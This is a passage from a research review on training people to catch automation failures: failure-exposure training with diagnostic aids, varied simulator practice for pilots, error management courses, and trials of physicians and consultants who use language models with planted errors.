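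The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
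| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students whose training included faults that the aid missed afterwards opened about a third more readings while the aid was silent than students whose training did not. They were also far more likely to notice the first fault that the aid missed after training (80% against 18%). Each group had only about ten people, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

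By the second missed fault, the two groups did about equally well. A single failure during the test had apparently taught the students who had only been warned what the others had learned in training. Training is still useful because it lets operators experience their first automation failure where it does no harm. Most of the students who had only been warned did not notice the first failure until the spacecraft was in an extremely critical state.

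The training did not make students any less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings when the aid named a fault, and about 74% of all students, including most of each group, followed its wrong diagnosis at the end. By then, even the students who saw no failures in training had seen the aid miss two faults.

### Does one kind of failure prepare people for another?

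These results suggest that training on one kind of automation failure doesn't prepare people for another. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more, and people who saw the automation miss faults watched the system more, but neither kind of training improved the other kind of checking. Bahner and colleagues also found that students who noticed the missed faults were no better at catching the wrong diagnosis.

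A further experiment compared the two kinds of training. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process. Depending on their group, the aid they used was fully reliable, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses or sometimes missed faults. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did.

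Training in which an aid misses faults might even make people more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis. If the aid sometimes overlooks a fault but is always right when it names one, trainees have good reason to believe its diagnoses. That belief could mislead them on the job, where the aid may name the wrong fault.

Bahner and colleagues consider this separation partly good, because an operator should be able to distrust one function of an aid without distrusting the rest. They recommend that training include failures of every main function of the aid, which means more work for instructors. A course for users of coding agents would therefore need both code with planted errors and code that works but leaves out something the user asked for. Practice in finding errors may not teach people to look for omissions.

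### What a single early failure changes

The training experiments compared people who had experienced several failures with people who had experienced none. Manzey and colleagues studied the effect of a single failure and varied when it occurred. They divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

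The students had already practised the task for about four hours and passed a 45-minute test in diagnosing faults by themselves, according to *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report on the same experiment. The experimenters had also told them to always cross-check the aid.

An early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Manzey and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do. But slow recovery is weak evidence for this, because trust would also recover slowly in a student who just tracked how often the aid had been right. An aid that fails once and then makes five correct diagnoses has been right 83% of the time, and after 20 correct diagnoses it has been right 95% of the time.

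The students whose aid first failed after 20 correct diagnoses provide better evidence. Their aid had also been right 95% of the time, but that one failure lowered their trust to slightly below its level at the start of the session.

Over two hours, students who had experienced an early automation failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. They kept checking this thoroughly even as their trust recovered. This is encouraging because the training aims to make people check more, and they may not have to stay distrustful to do so.

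It also suggests that the loop between trust and checking is weaker than it sounds. Trust rose among students who saw only correct diagnoses, but they did not check significantly less over time or become more likely to follow bad advice.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
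| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

If long periods of reliable automation make people careless, the students without an earlier failure should have done worse after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. They did slightly better, although the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop in students who know an experimenter is recording them. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work these effects develop over months and years.

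In total, 9 of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. This is the most direct evidence that experiencing a failure prevents commission errors, but it isn't very strong. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 30. If the earlier failure had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time, according to an exact test.

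### Checking without taking anything in

Some people check wrong advice and still follow it. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading and five had opened them all. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five could not answer correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis would have led them to expect, when it was much too low.

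Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They had found signs of it in another experiment with 56 students, 42 of whom worked with an aid. Eighteen of the 42 followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed something did not fit. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

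Trainees might learn to open the right displays and then accept the aid's answer anyway, and an instructor who only counts the readings they open would miss this. It would probably help to ask trainees what each reading shows and which fault it points to, ideally before they see the aid's diagnosis.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. It also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, whether people work alone or in teams.

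In the Berlin experiments, the experimenters explicitly warned the 42 students who had a diagnostic aid that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, 43% of these students still followed the first wrong one. Of the 14 students who had to diagnose the same fault without an aid, 13 got it right. The warned students had received the same basic training, so most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis could probably have found the right one themselves.

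Evidence also supports the claim about simple practice. The review describes a 2001 study in which up to 60 minutes of training did not reduce complacency. In a later experiment on the same question, Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training with automation in a flight simulation. Participants had to detect the automation's malfunctions while steering and managing fuel, and its reliability was low, moderate or high. The researchers emphasise the effect of reliability on complacency, which was worse when reliability was constantly high.

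Longer practice fails to help when the automation is reliable, probably because an additional half hour mostly shows trainees more correct outputs, which raise trust. What trainees experience during practice should matter more than how long it lasts.

The results on failure exposure qualify the review's conclusion. Seeing wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more, and students who had experienced one early failure were less likely to follow bad advice later. Manzey, who co-wrote the review, concluded with colleagues in 2012 that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

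The review's conclusion goes too far if readers take it to mean that no training can reduce automation bias. It is right if "prevent" means eliminate, because 2 of the 44 students who had experienced an earlier failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. It also applies fully to training with the wrong kind of failure, after which 74% of Bahner's students followed bad advice.

### Rejecting good advice

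Training that shows operators the automation failing could also make them reject correct outputs. If it only makes them more suspicious, it changes c, their general tendency to accept or reject outputs, without raising d', their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people used a generative AI tool less when they saw it make more errors. The 577 participants worked on diagrams, and the researchers planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the tool's output. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so on this evidence instructors need not avoid planting errors in easy tasks.

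Using a tool less may be reasonable when half its output is wrong. The experiment would be evidence of a drawback if people kept avoiding the tool after it became reliable, or rejected outputs they could see were right.

In the Berlin results, students who had experienced an early failure opened more readings but did not take significantly longer to decide about a diagnosis, which is mildly reassuring. But Manzey and colleagues do not report how often these students rejected correct diagnoses, so their results can't show whether the students became more discerning or just more suspicious.

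Even a small rise in wrongful rejections matters when failures are rare. The number of good outputs an operator rejects for each additional error she catches is

(r × rise in share of right outputs rejected) / ((1 − r) × rise in share of wrong outputs caught)

Suppose training raises the share of wrong outputs caught by 16 percentage points, as the early failure did, and the share of correct outputs rejected by 3 points, a figure invented for illustration. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the operator rejects about 1.7 more correct outputs for each additional wrong one she catches. If it is right 99% of the time, she rejects about 19. This may be worthwhile when a missed error means an overlooked tumour and a rejection takes a few minutes of rechecking, but not when the errors are typing mistakes in an internal memo.

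Trainees may also overestimate how often the aid fails. Bahner's students saw it miss two faults out of ten, since an exercise with a realistic failure rate would usually contain no failures. An instructor can explain that the failures are planted and tell trainees how often the real system fails. Scoring trainees on accepting correct outputs as well as catching wrong ones would discourage them from distrusting every output.

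### How long the effect lasts, and whether it reaches another system

The students in the 2012 experiment kept checking more thoroughly for two hours after the early failure. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day they were trained. These results show that the effect can last after trust recovers, but they don't show that it lasts through a month of ordinary work with a reliable aid.

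In the experiment that tested people a week after training, those who had trained with different kinds of failure began the test with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the session. An attitude formed in training can therefore change within hours as people gain new experience with the aid. The training may still have had an effect, though, because people can keep checking the aid after their trust in it has recovered.

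Everyone in the Berlin experiments trained and was tested on the same simulation with the same aid, so the results can't show whether the benefit transfers to another system. The closest evidence is discouraging, since practice with faults the aid missed did not make students check even that same aid's diagnoses. Someone who has learned to question one aid's diagnoses might still question another's, because those two tasks are more alike than noticing a fault and diagnosing one.

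To test whether the benefit carries over to a different aid, researchers could train two groups with the same aid, showing wrong diagnoses to only one group, and then test both groups with another aid. Until there is good evidence that it does, it is safer for employers to repeat the training whenever they change the system, using failures of the new system.

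## Training with varied and unpredictable practice

Airline pilots practise engine failures, stalls and other emergencies in a simulator every six months, but some have crashed after mishandling an emergency they had dealt with correctly many times in training. This may be because the training is too predictable. If the instructor announces an engine failure and it comes at the usual moment, the pilot practises handling the failure but gets no practice at noticing it. In varied practice, the problems, their order and their details change, so the trainee can't predict the next problem.

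### The same emergencies, expected and unexpected

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how well the usual training works. Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots, half of them captains, made three flights in a 747 simulator over about two hours. They faced three kinds of emergency from their regular training, both in the familiar form and under less predictable circumstances. These included a stall, in which the wings lose lift because air no longer flows smoothly over them, and wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Van Oorschot's master's thesis, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance in Surprise Situations* (2017), describes how the versions differed.

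| Emergency | As in training | Less predictable version |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | The pilot slows the aircraft into a stall on purpose | A sudden change of wind causes the stall, once in the climb and once at high altitude |
| Wind shear on approach | The pilot hears about the conditions beforehand, and an alarm sounds | No advance warning, and the alarm is off |
| Engine failure on take-off | The engine fails just after the aircraft is too fast to stop | The same failure, which half of the pilots met on their first take-off |

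All eighteen pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the experiment. In the other versions, they often struggled or made critical errors. They also took longer to respond, and their responses varied much more between pilots.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of surprise, because switching off the wind-shear alarm removed information as well as predictability. Pilots might have done worse even if they had expected the wind shear. On the other hand, van Oorschot notes that these three flights contained more emergencies than an average pilot sees in a year. This probably made the pilots alert to trouble, so a failure on a routine flight might surprise them more.

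Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated the effect of surprise more carefully. Twenty airline pilots learned a stall recovery procedure and practised it in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once after an announcement and once by surprise. To create the surprise, the experimenters told the pilots that the second half of the session would be about motion illusions. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to look down at a scale and rate how sick he felt. Half the pilots had the surprise first.

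| | Stall announced | Stall by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began the recovery by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots followed the procedure less well, and none followed it better. Some of the extra two seconds must come from looking away from the instruments. Distraction explains the wrong steps less well, because pilots took them after noticing that something was wrong. Every pilot still recovered without exceeding a critical safety limit. Many also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, which suggests that they had not fully learned the procedure. Landman and colleagues accept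 that better-trained pilots might have been less affected by the surprise.

In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014) also gave airline pilots a surprise stall, and fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure from their briefing. The test had no announced stall for comparison, so it can't show how much of this was due to surprise.

### What a predictable drill leaves out

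An operator has to recognise an emergency before she can choose the right response to it:

P(handled correctly) = P(recognised in time) × P(right response once recognised)

In an announced drill, the pilot is practically certain to recognise the problem, so the score reflects only the response. To use invented figures, if pilots recognise an unannounced stall in time 60% of the time and then respond correctly 95% of the time, they handle 57% of stalls correctly. Raising correct responses to 99% through more drilling would increase that total only to 59%, while raising recognition to 80% through other training would increase it to 76%. A pilot could therefore pass every check and still be badly prepared. Geven, one of the researchers in the 747 experiment, argued that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that ordinary drills leave this out.

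The formula leaves out that surprise can also impair the response. Psychologists explain this with the idea of a frame, which is a person's current understanding of the situation. The frame guides what the person looks at and which actions come to mind. A pilot who thinks he is taking part in a test of motion illusions has to give up that frame before he can think of the stall procedure. One pilot in Landman's study said he had a different mental image of the task and "had to switch".

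Startle and surprise are different reactions. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) defines startle as a fast, automatic reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. It can disrupt complex movements for up to ten seconds. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive, so it can build slowly, and it can also occur when an expected event doesn't happen. An American database of incident reports from 1994 to 2013 contained 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. An instructor who adds a loud bang to a familiar drill makes it more startling, but the pilot still knows which failure is coming.

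Airlines have practical reasons for keeping drills predictable. Van Oorschot points out that a pilot in the simulator costs money and carries no passengers. The regular proficiency check is highly standardised, and pilots who fail it can't fly again until they pass another. Airlines therefore tend to spend their limited simulator time on what the check covers. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, however, recommends varying the type and timing of emergencies wherever possible.

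### Thirty minutes of practice and a new combination of failures

Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO tested whether varied practice helps. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. The aircraft was largely unfamiliar to them, although nearly all had flown light twin-engine aircraft earlier in their careers.

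The training covered flying with uneven engine power. If one engine fails, the other makes the aircraft turn and roll towards the dead engine. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and ailerons, movable surfaces on the tail and wings, but they work only if air flows past them fast enough. Below about 80 knots in this aircraft, they could not balance one engine at full power. A pilot who feels the aircraft slowing is tempted to add power, which makes it roll more at such low speeds.

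All the pilots practised the same failures in 14 short runs. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, four were low passes over a runway with a rudder fault, and four were low passes with an engine failure.

| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new problem | The experimenters explained what would fail and how to respond | The experimenters said only that something would fail |
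| After the first attempt | The experimenters said that the next run was a repetition | The experimenters explained the fault and how to respond |
| Order | All runs of one kind, then all of the next | Two runs of one kind, then two of another |
| Details | Almost the same every time | Side, timing, wind, visibility and other details changed |

Each group flew for about 30 minutes. Both received the explanations, but the varied group had to try to work out each problem first. These pilots took longer to name the rudder fault throughout practice, and longer to name the engine failure in their first set of low passes. An instructor watching both groups could easily have concluded that predictable practice was working better.

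The main test was a surprise. Pilots took off from a different airport with a shorter runway, expecting to fly a circuit and land. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power during the take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Pilots had practised an engine failure and a rudder fault separately but never together. To land safely, a pilot could keep the speed high or descend steeply with little power. Reducing power on the good engine also helped.

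| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine at 80 knots | 56% | 19% |

This is a very large difference for half an hour of training. If the two kinds of practice were equally effective, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 180 experiments. But each group had ten pilots, so the true size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 87 percentage points.

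The power settings help explain the landings. Three pilots from the predictable group added power after the ailerons had stopped working, which made things worse. Pilots from the varied group used less power at low speed and found the failures easier to understand.

The pilots given varied practice were not clearly faster at recognising the failures. They took an average of 22 seconds to name the engine failure, compared with 20.5 seconds in the other group. They named the rudder fault sooner, but so few pilots named it at all that the difference could easily be due to chance. This doesn't fit well with the idea that varied practice mainly trains recognition. Here it seems to have taught pilots how speed, power and control depend on one another, so that they knew how to handle an aircraft that was already malfunctioning.

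### Reasons the gap may be too large

Van Oorschot says that the team deliberately made the predictable training one-sided, to resemble potentially poor industry practice. Many airlines already offer less one-sided training, so their pilots would probably gain less from a switch to varied practice.

Another possible reason is that the surprise test, a right-engine failure, was somewhat less familiar to the predictable group. According to the schedule of runs, those pilots had met a right-engine failure only in take-offs they were supposed to abort, whereas the varied group had also practised flying on after one. Wider coverage is one benefit of varied practice, but an instructor could provide it without keeping the failures secret or mixing their order.

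Three pilots in the varied group also lost the use of their ailerons during practice and may have learned directly from it. The difference in landings remained statistically significant after excluding these pilots.

The varied group had surprise, changing details and mixed order, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. There are reasons to expect each to help. When irrelevant details keep changing, a trainee can more easily see which features of a problem matter. Mixing the order makes the trainee choose a solution for each problem, whereas a student who does twenty division problems in a row never has to decide whether to divide.

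The surprise test came soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until the next simulator session. The pilots were also experienced, averaging more than 8,000 flight hours. Someone who is still learning to keep an aircraft level may need to repeat one manoeuvre several times before mixing it with others.

### Principles carried over, but perhaps not a general skill

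Before the main test, pilots faced another surprise, unrelated to engines or rudders. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. A pilot could discover the fault by noticing that the aircraft still climbed and handled normally. If varied practice had taught pilots to cope with surprise in general, the varied group should have done better here too.

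Pilots in the varied group did not do significantly better than those in the predictable group. They took 118 seconds on average to name the fault, compared with 136 seconds for the predictable group. The groups gave similar ratings for how surprised they were and how easily they understood what had happened.

Inside Science attributed the varied group's success to practice at shifting frames. The airspeed test suggests a narrower explanation, that these pilots applied principles they had practised, much as Casner's trainees did when they moved from a small aircraft to a jet. Learning to manage uneven power prepared them for a new problem with uneven power, but did not noticeably help them with a faulty instrument.

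The evidence for this limit is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. Nine pilots in each group gave usable times in the airspeed test, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster for the varied group. Varied practice could therefore still have a useful general benefit. But an airline can't count on one, so its varied practice should cover each principle it wants pilots to know.

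### Courses that encourage mistakes

Studies of error management training, often in software courses, support a similar conclusion with many more people. Trainees explore a program with little step-by-step guidance, and the instructor tells them that mistakes are a useful part of learning. Someone learning to use a spreadsheet might have to work out why a total is wrong. The trainees make the errors themselves, unlike in failure-exposure training, where the automation makes them.

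Keith and Frese (2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a meta-analysis. They compared this method with courses that steered people away from errors or let them explore without encouraging mistakes. Overall, people who had error management training scored 0.44 standard deviations higher. The advantage depended heavily on the test:

| Task after training | Advantage in standard deviations | Chance that a person with error management training does better |
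|---|---|---|
| Similar to the practised tasks | 0.20 | 56% |
| Needs a new solution | 0.80 | 71% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. For tasks like those in the course, the choice of method hardly matters. If employees will use the same few functions every day, clear step-by-step instructions may be better because they are quicker to teach. The case for encouraging mistakes is much stronger if people will have to solve problems the course did not cover.

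The benefit was also larger after training than during it. Similarly, pilots in the Delft experiment who were slower in practice did better later. A company that judges its courses by how smoothly trainees complete the exercises may therefore keep the worse course. It would learn more by testing trainees at the end on a task they have not practised.

A new task in these studies may be only partly new. In a typical software experiment, the new task is a harder problem in the program people have just learned to use. Like the airspeed test, the meta-analysis gives no reason to expect that people who learned from their mistakes in a spreadsheet will be better at supervising a chemical plant.

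The two methods also handle errors differently. In the varied practice at Delft, pilots got an explanation after their first attempt at each problem and then tried again, so they did not have to discover everything alone. The explanation matters when a trainee can draw the wrong lesson from a mistake. For example, a pilot who adds power, loses control and never learns why might conclude that she should have added power sooner.

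### Later training studies with airline pilots

Later studies of related methods have had mixed results. *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023) examined whether pilots should experience a stall as it develops. Some instructors worry that pilots who fly past the alarms in training will learn to ignore them.

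Forty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls. Half slowed the aircraft themselves and let the warnings build up before they recovered. The others started from a paused simulation and had to act as soon as it resumed, so they never saw the stall develop. Afterwards, an unexpected gust caused a stall while the pilots were adjusting the autopilot.

The first group began to push the nose down after 2.36 seconds on average, and the second after 2.49 seconds. Flying past the alarms had not made pilots significantly slower, and judging from the published averages, it is unlikely to have slowed them by more than about 0.2 seconds. The training also made no significant difference to how steadily they controlled the aircraft.

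The remaining results are harder to interpret. Pilots who had let the stall develop pushed the nose down less forcefully than before training, while the other group did not. A gentler push may mean the pilot is less startled, but a firm one can save altitude. The pilots who had let the stall develop also felt more time pressure in the surprise test. They were better at telling stalls from false alarms, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The researchers conclude that experiencing the whole stall helps pilots, but their data support a weaker conclusion, that it does little harm and may help pilots recognise a stall. The experiment did not repeat the one on varied practice, because both groups always knew which stage of a stall they were about to practise.

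Another approach is to teach pilots how to handle surprise. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM developed a short technique to use after an unexpected event and tried it with forty KLM pilots. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) reports that pilots who used the technique collected information better after such an event. Classroom teaching combined with coaching in the simulator worked better than classroom teaching alone, and the whole course fitted into an ordinary training session.

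This is some evidence for the kind of general skill that did not show up in the airspeed test. But a pilot who has just learned a technique for collecting information will probably be rated better at collecting it, and that rating is a less demanding test than landing a damaged aircraft. NLR also found that pilots would need to repeat the training for the technique to stay effective. The two methods could complement each other, since a pilot who has calmed down and looked at her instruments still needs to understand what they mean.

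Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research for the American aviation regulator in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* and judged that a formal meta-analysis was not possible. They expect the need for such training to grow. Like Bainbridge, they doubt that anyone can list every fault in advance, and they expect the remaining emergencies to become rarer and less alike as automation prevents the common ones.

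Airlines could test fairly cheaply how long the benefit of varied practice lasts, because their pilots already return to the simulator every six months. Half of the pilots could practise the required emergencies in blocks, and the other half in a mixed and unannounced order. At the next session, before any refresher, instructors could give both groups the same unannounced combination of failures.

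## Courses and instructions for working with AI tools

Few people who use an AI assistant at work get training comparable to a pilot's simulator sessions. The courses researchers have studied last from 20 minutes to 20 hours, and most combine several kinds of content. A user can master one kind and stay weak at another, so each kind needs its own test.

| What the course teaches | What would show that it worked |
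|---|---|
| How to write requests | The AI gives trained users better answers than untrained users on tasks the course did not cover |
| How the system works | Trained users are better at predicting what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation |
| Where the system fails | Trained users reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones |
| A fixed procedure for checking | Trained users still follow it weeks later, and it catches enough errors to justify the time |

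A course on prompting (writing requests to an AI tool) can improve the AI's advice before the user judges it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that language models tended to repeat the mistakes in users' reasoning, so people who started with a worse answer got worse advice. Instruction in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice significantly but did not stop errors from spreading. Scoring the AI's advice separately from the user's final answer shows which of the two a course has improved.

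A quiz is not enough to evaluate a course on how the system works, because Kieras and Bovair's experiments with the starship panel suggest that such knowledge helps only if people can use it to work out what to do. Counting completed steps is not enough to evaluate training in a checking procedure either, because some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

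All of these tests need a comparison group that has not taken the course. Several randomised trials of trained AI users lack one because they randomised something other than the course.

### Physicians in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at LUMS, a university in Lahore, have run three randomised trials with physicians who had completed training in language models. The first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, began with 60 physicians. After the training, the researchers randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with a language model. The physicians had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes (short descriptions of patients). Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

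The 58 physicians who finished scored 71.4% on average with the model and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 22.8 to 32.2. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

The trial measured the benefit of having the model, which was large. Everyone in it had taken the training, so it can't show whether untrained physicians would have gained less. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their result underscores the need for AI education.

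An earlier trial makes that conclusion tempting. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave GPT-4 to some of their 50 physicians. As *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One way to compare the two trials is to ask how much of the model's lead the physicians managed to use:

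share of the lead used = gain from having the model / lead of the model alone over physicians without it

In Pakistan this was 27.5 / (27.5 + 11.5), or about 70%. In the earlier trial it was 2 / 16, or about 13%, using the adjusted differences. Goh and colleagues suggested that poor prompting might explain why their physicians gained so little, but they did not test this.

Training could explain the contrast, but so could other differences between the studies. The physicians in Pakistan scored far lower without the model, so they had more room to improve and perhaps more reason to accept its suggestions. The vignettes and grading also differed. The 13% figure is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the gain runs from −4 to 8 points.

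### Trained physicians and deliberate errors

Qazi and colleagues' second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place between June and August 2025 and tested how trained physicians respond to wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), lists this training as a condition of taking part.

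Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three vignettes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
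|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes with unaltered advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those, the reasoning score must have fallen by about 28 points on the other three, and correct first choices by about 37. The drops on the altered vignettes could be smaller, because physicians who noticed an error may also have stopped trusting good advice.

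The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because the researchers randomised the errors and not the training. The effect of the training would be

harm prevented = fall among untrained physicians − fall among trained physicians

The trial measured only the loss among trained physicians, which was 14 points. The training prevented almost half of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, but none of it if they would also have lost 14. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning both the training and the errors, which would take four groups of physicians instead of two.

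The third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six vignettes. Half of the physicians saw only the advice, and the other half also saw two cues. One cue stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The other showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three other language models. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

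In this study too, everyone had AI training, so the gain came from the traffic-light display. A course can teach physicians that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong, but the display suggested which of its answers to doubt. Physicians who rely on the display could still be misled if the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Consultants given ChatGPT and a short course

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomised training and the tool together in a trial at the consulting firm BCG. They report the trial's size as 573 consultants in their abstract and 986 in their description of the method. Of these, 487 submitted work on the tasks.

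One group of consultants got GPT-4 through ChatGPT and a 20-minute course on using it for technical problems. The other group got an equally long course on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer questions, and on other public resources. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, chosen at random from coding, statistics and prediction. Consultants do not normally do this kind of work, and the researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them on its own.

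BCG data scientists working without generative AI set the benchmark. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction, but as a group they still did not match the data scientists. Those who already had some coding skills matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but remained far behind on prediction.

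Afterwards, all the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Those who had used it did no better than the others, so their higher scores with it did not mean they had learned data science. They had failed to gain task knowledge, which differs from losing skills they already had.

In another test, more directly relevant to skill with automation, the consultants guessed which problems ChatGPT could solve. Those who had used it guessed less accurately than those who had not, and they were overconfident in its abilities. An hour or more of successful work with a tool may lead people to overestimate it, much as people trust a diagnostic aid more after a run of correct diagnoses. A course that showed only how to get good results could increase this overconfidence.

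The same people got both ChatGPT and the course, so neither the gain in output nor the worse guesses can be attributed to ChatGPT or the course alone. A third group with ChatGPT but no course would have separated their effects. Many consultants did not hand in their work, so even the combined gain depends on who did.

### A set procedure for office workers

In an experiment reported in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of the clothing company Gap the same tool and varied only the instructions. The tool was Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. The employees worked in pairs on the first task and alone on the second.

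Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in its part of the company. Half the pairs had to meet by video, discuss the plan, and then ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript. The others could work as they liked.

| | Free use of Copilot | Set procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a document | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
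| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |

The procedure seems to have taken time away from the writing. Some pairs could not connect with each other, and some met but then used Copilot separately. Copilot also had to write the draft from a conversation, without the employees' other knowledge of their company. Even the pairs that followed the procedure as intended averaged 12.5 points, lower than the pairs without it.

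It is uncertain how much damage the procedure did. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the documents and favoured long ones, and adjusting for length reduced the difference from about 5.0 points to 3.3. Time of day may also have contributed, because all the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning. Farach and colleagues calculate that afternoon tiredness would have to be about three times as harmful as the largest effects in earlier research to explain the whole difference.

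This procedure governed how pairs produced a draft, and nobody had planted errors in Copilot's output, so the result is weak evidence against fixed procedures for checking. It does suggest testing a procedure under real deadlines before requiring everyone to use it.

For the second task, employees responded to three concerns about AI at the company, such as its effect on jobs. Beforehand, the pairs that had followed the procedure learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" by giving it context and refining its answers over several rounds. The others had standard training in Copilot's features and basic prompts.

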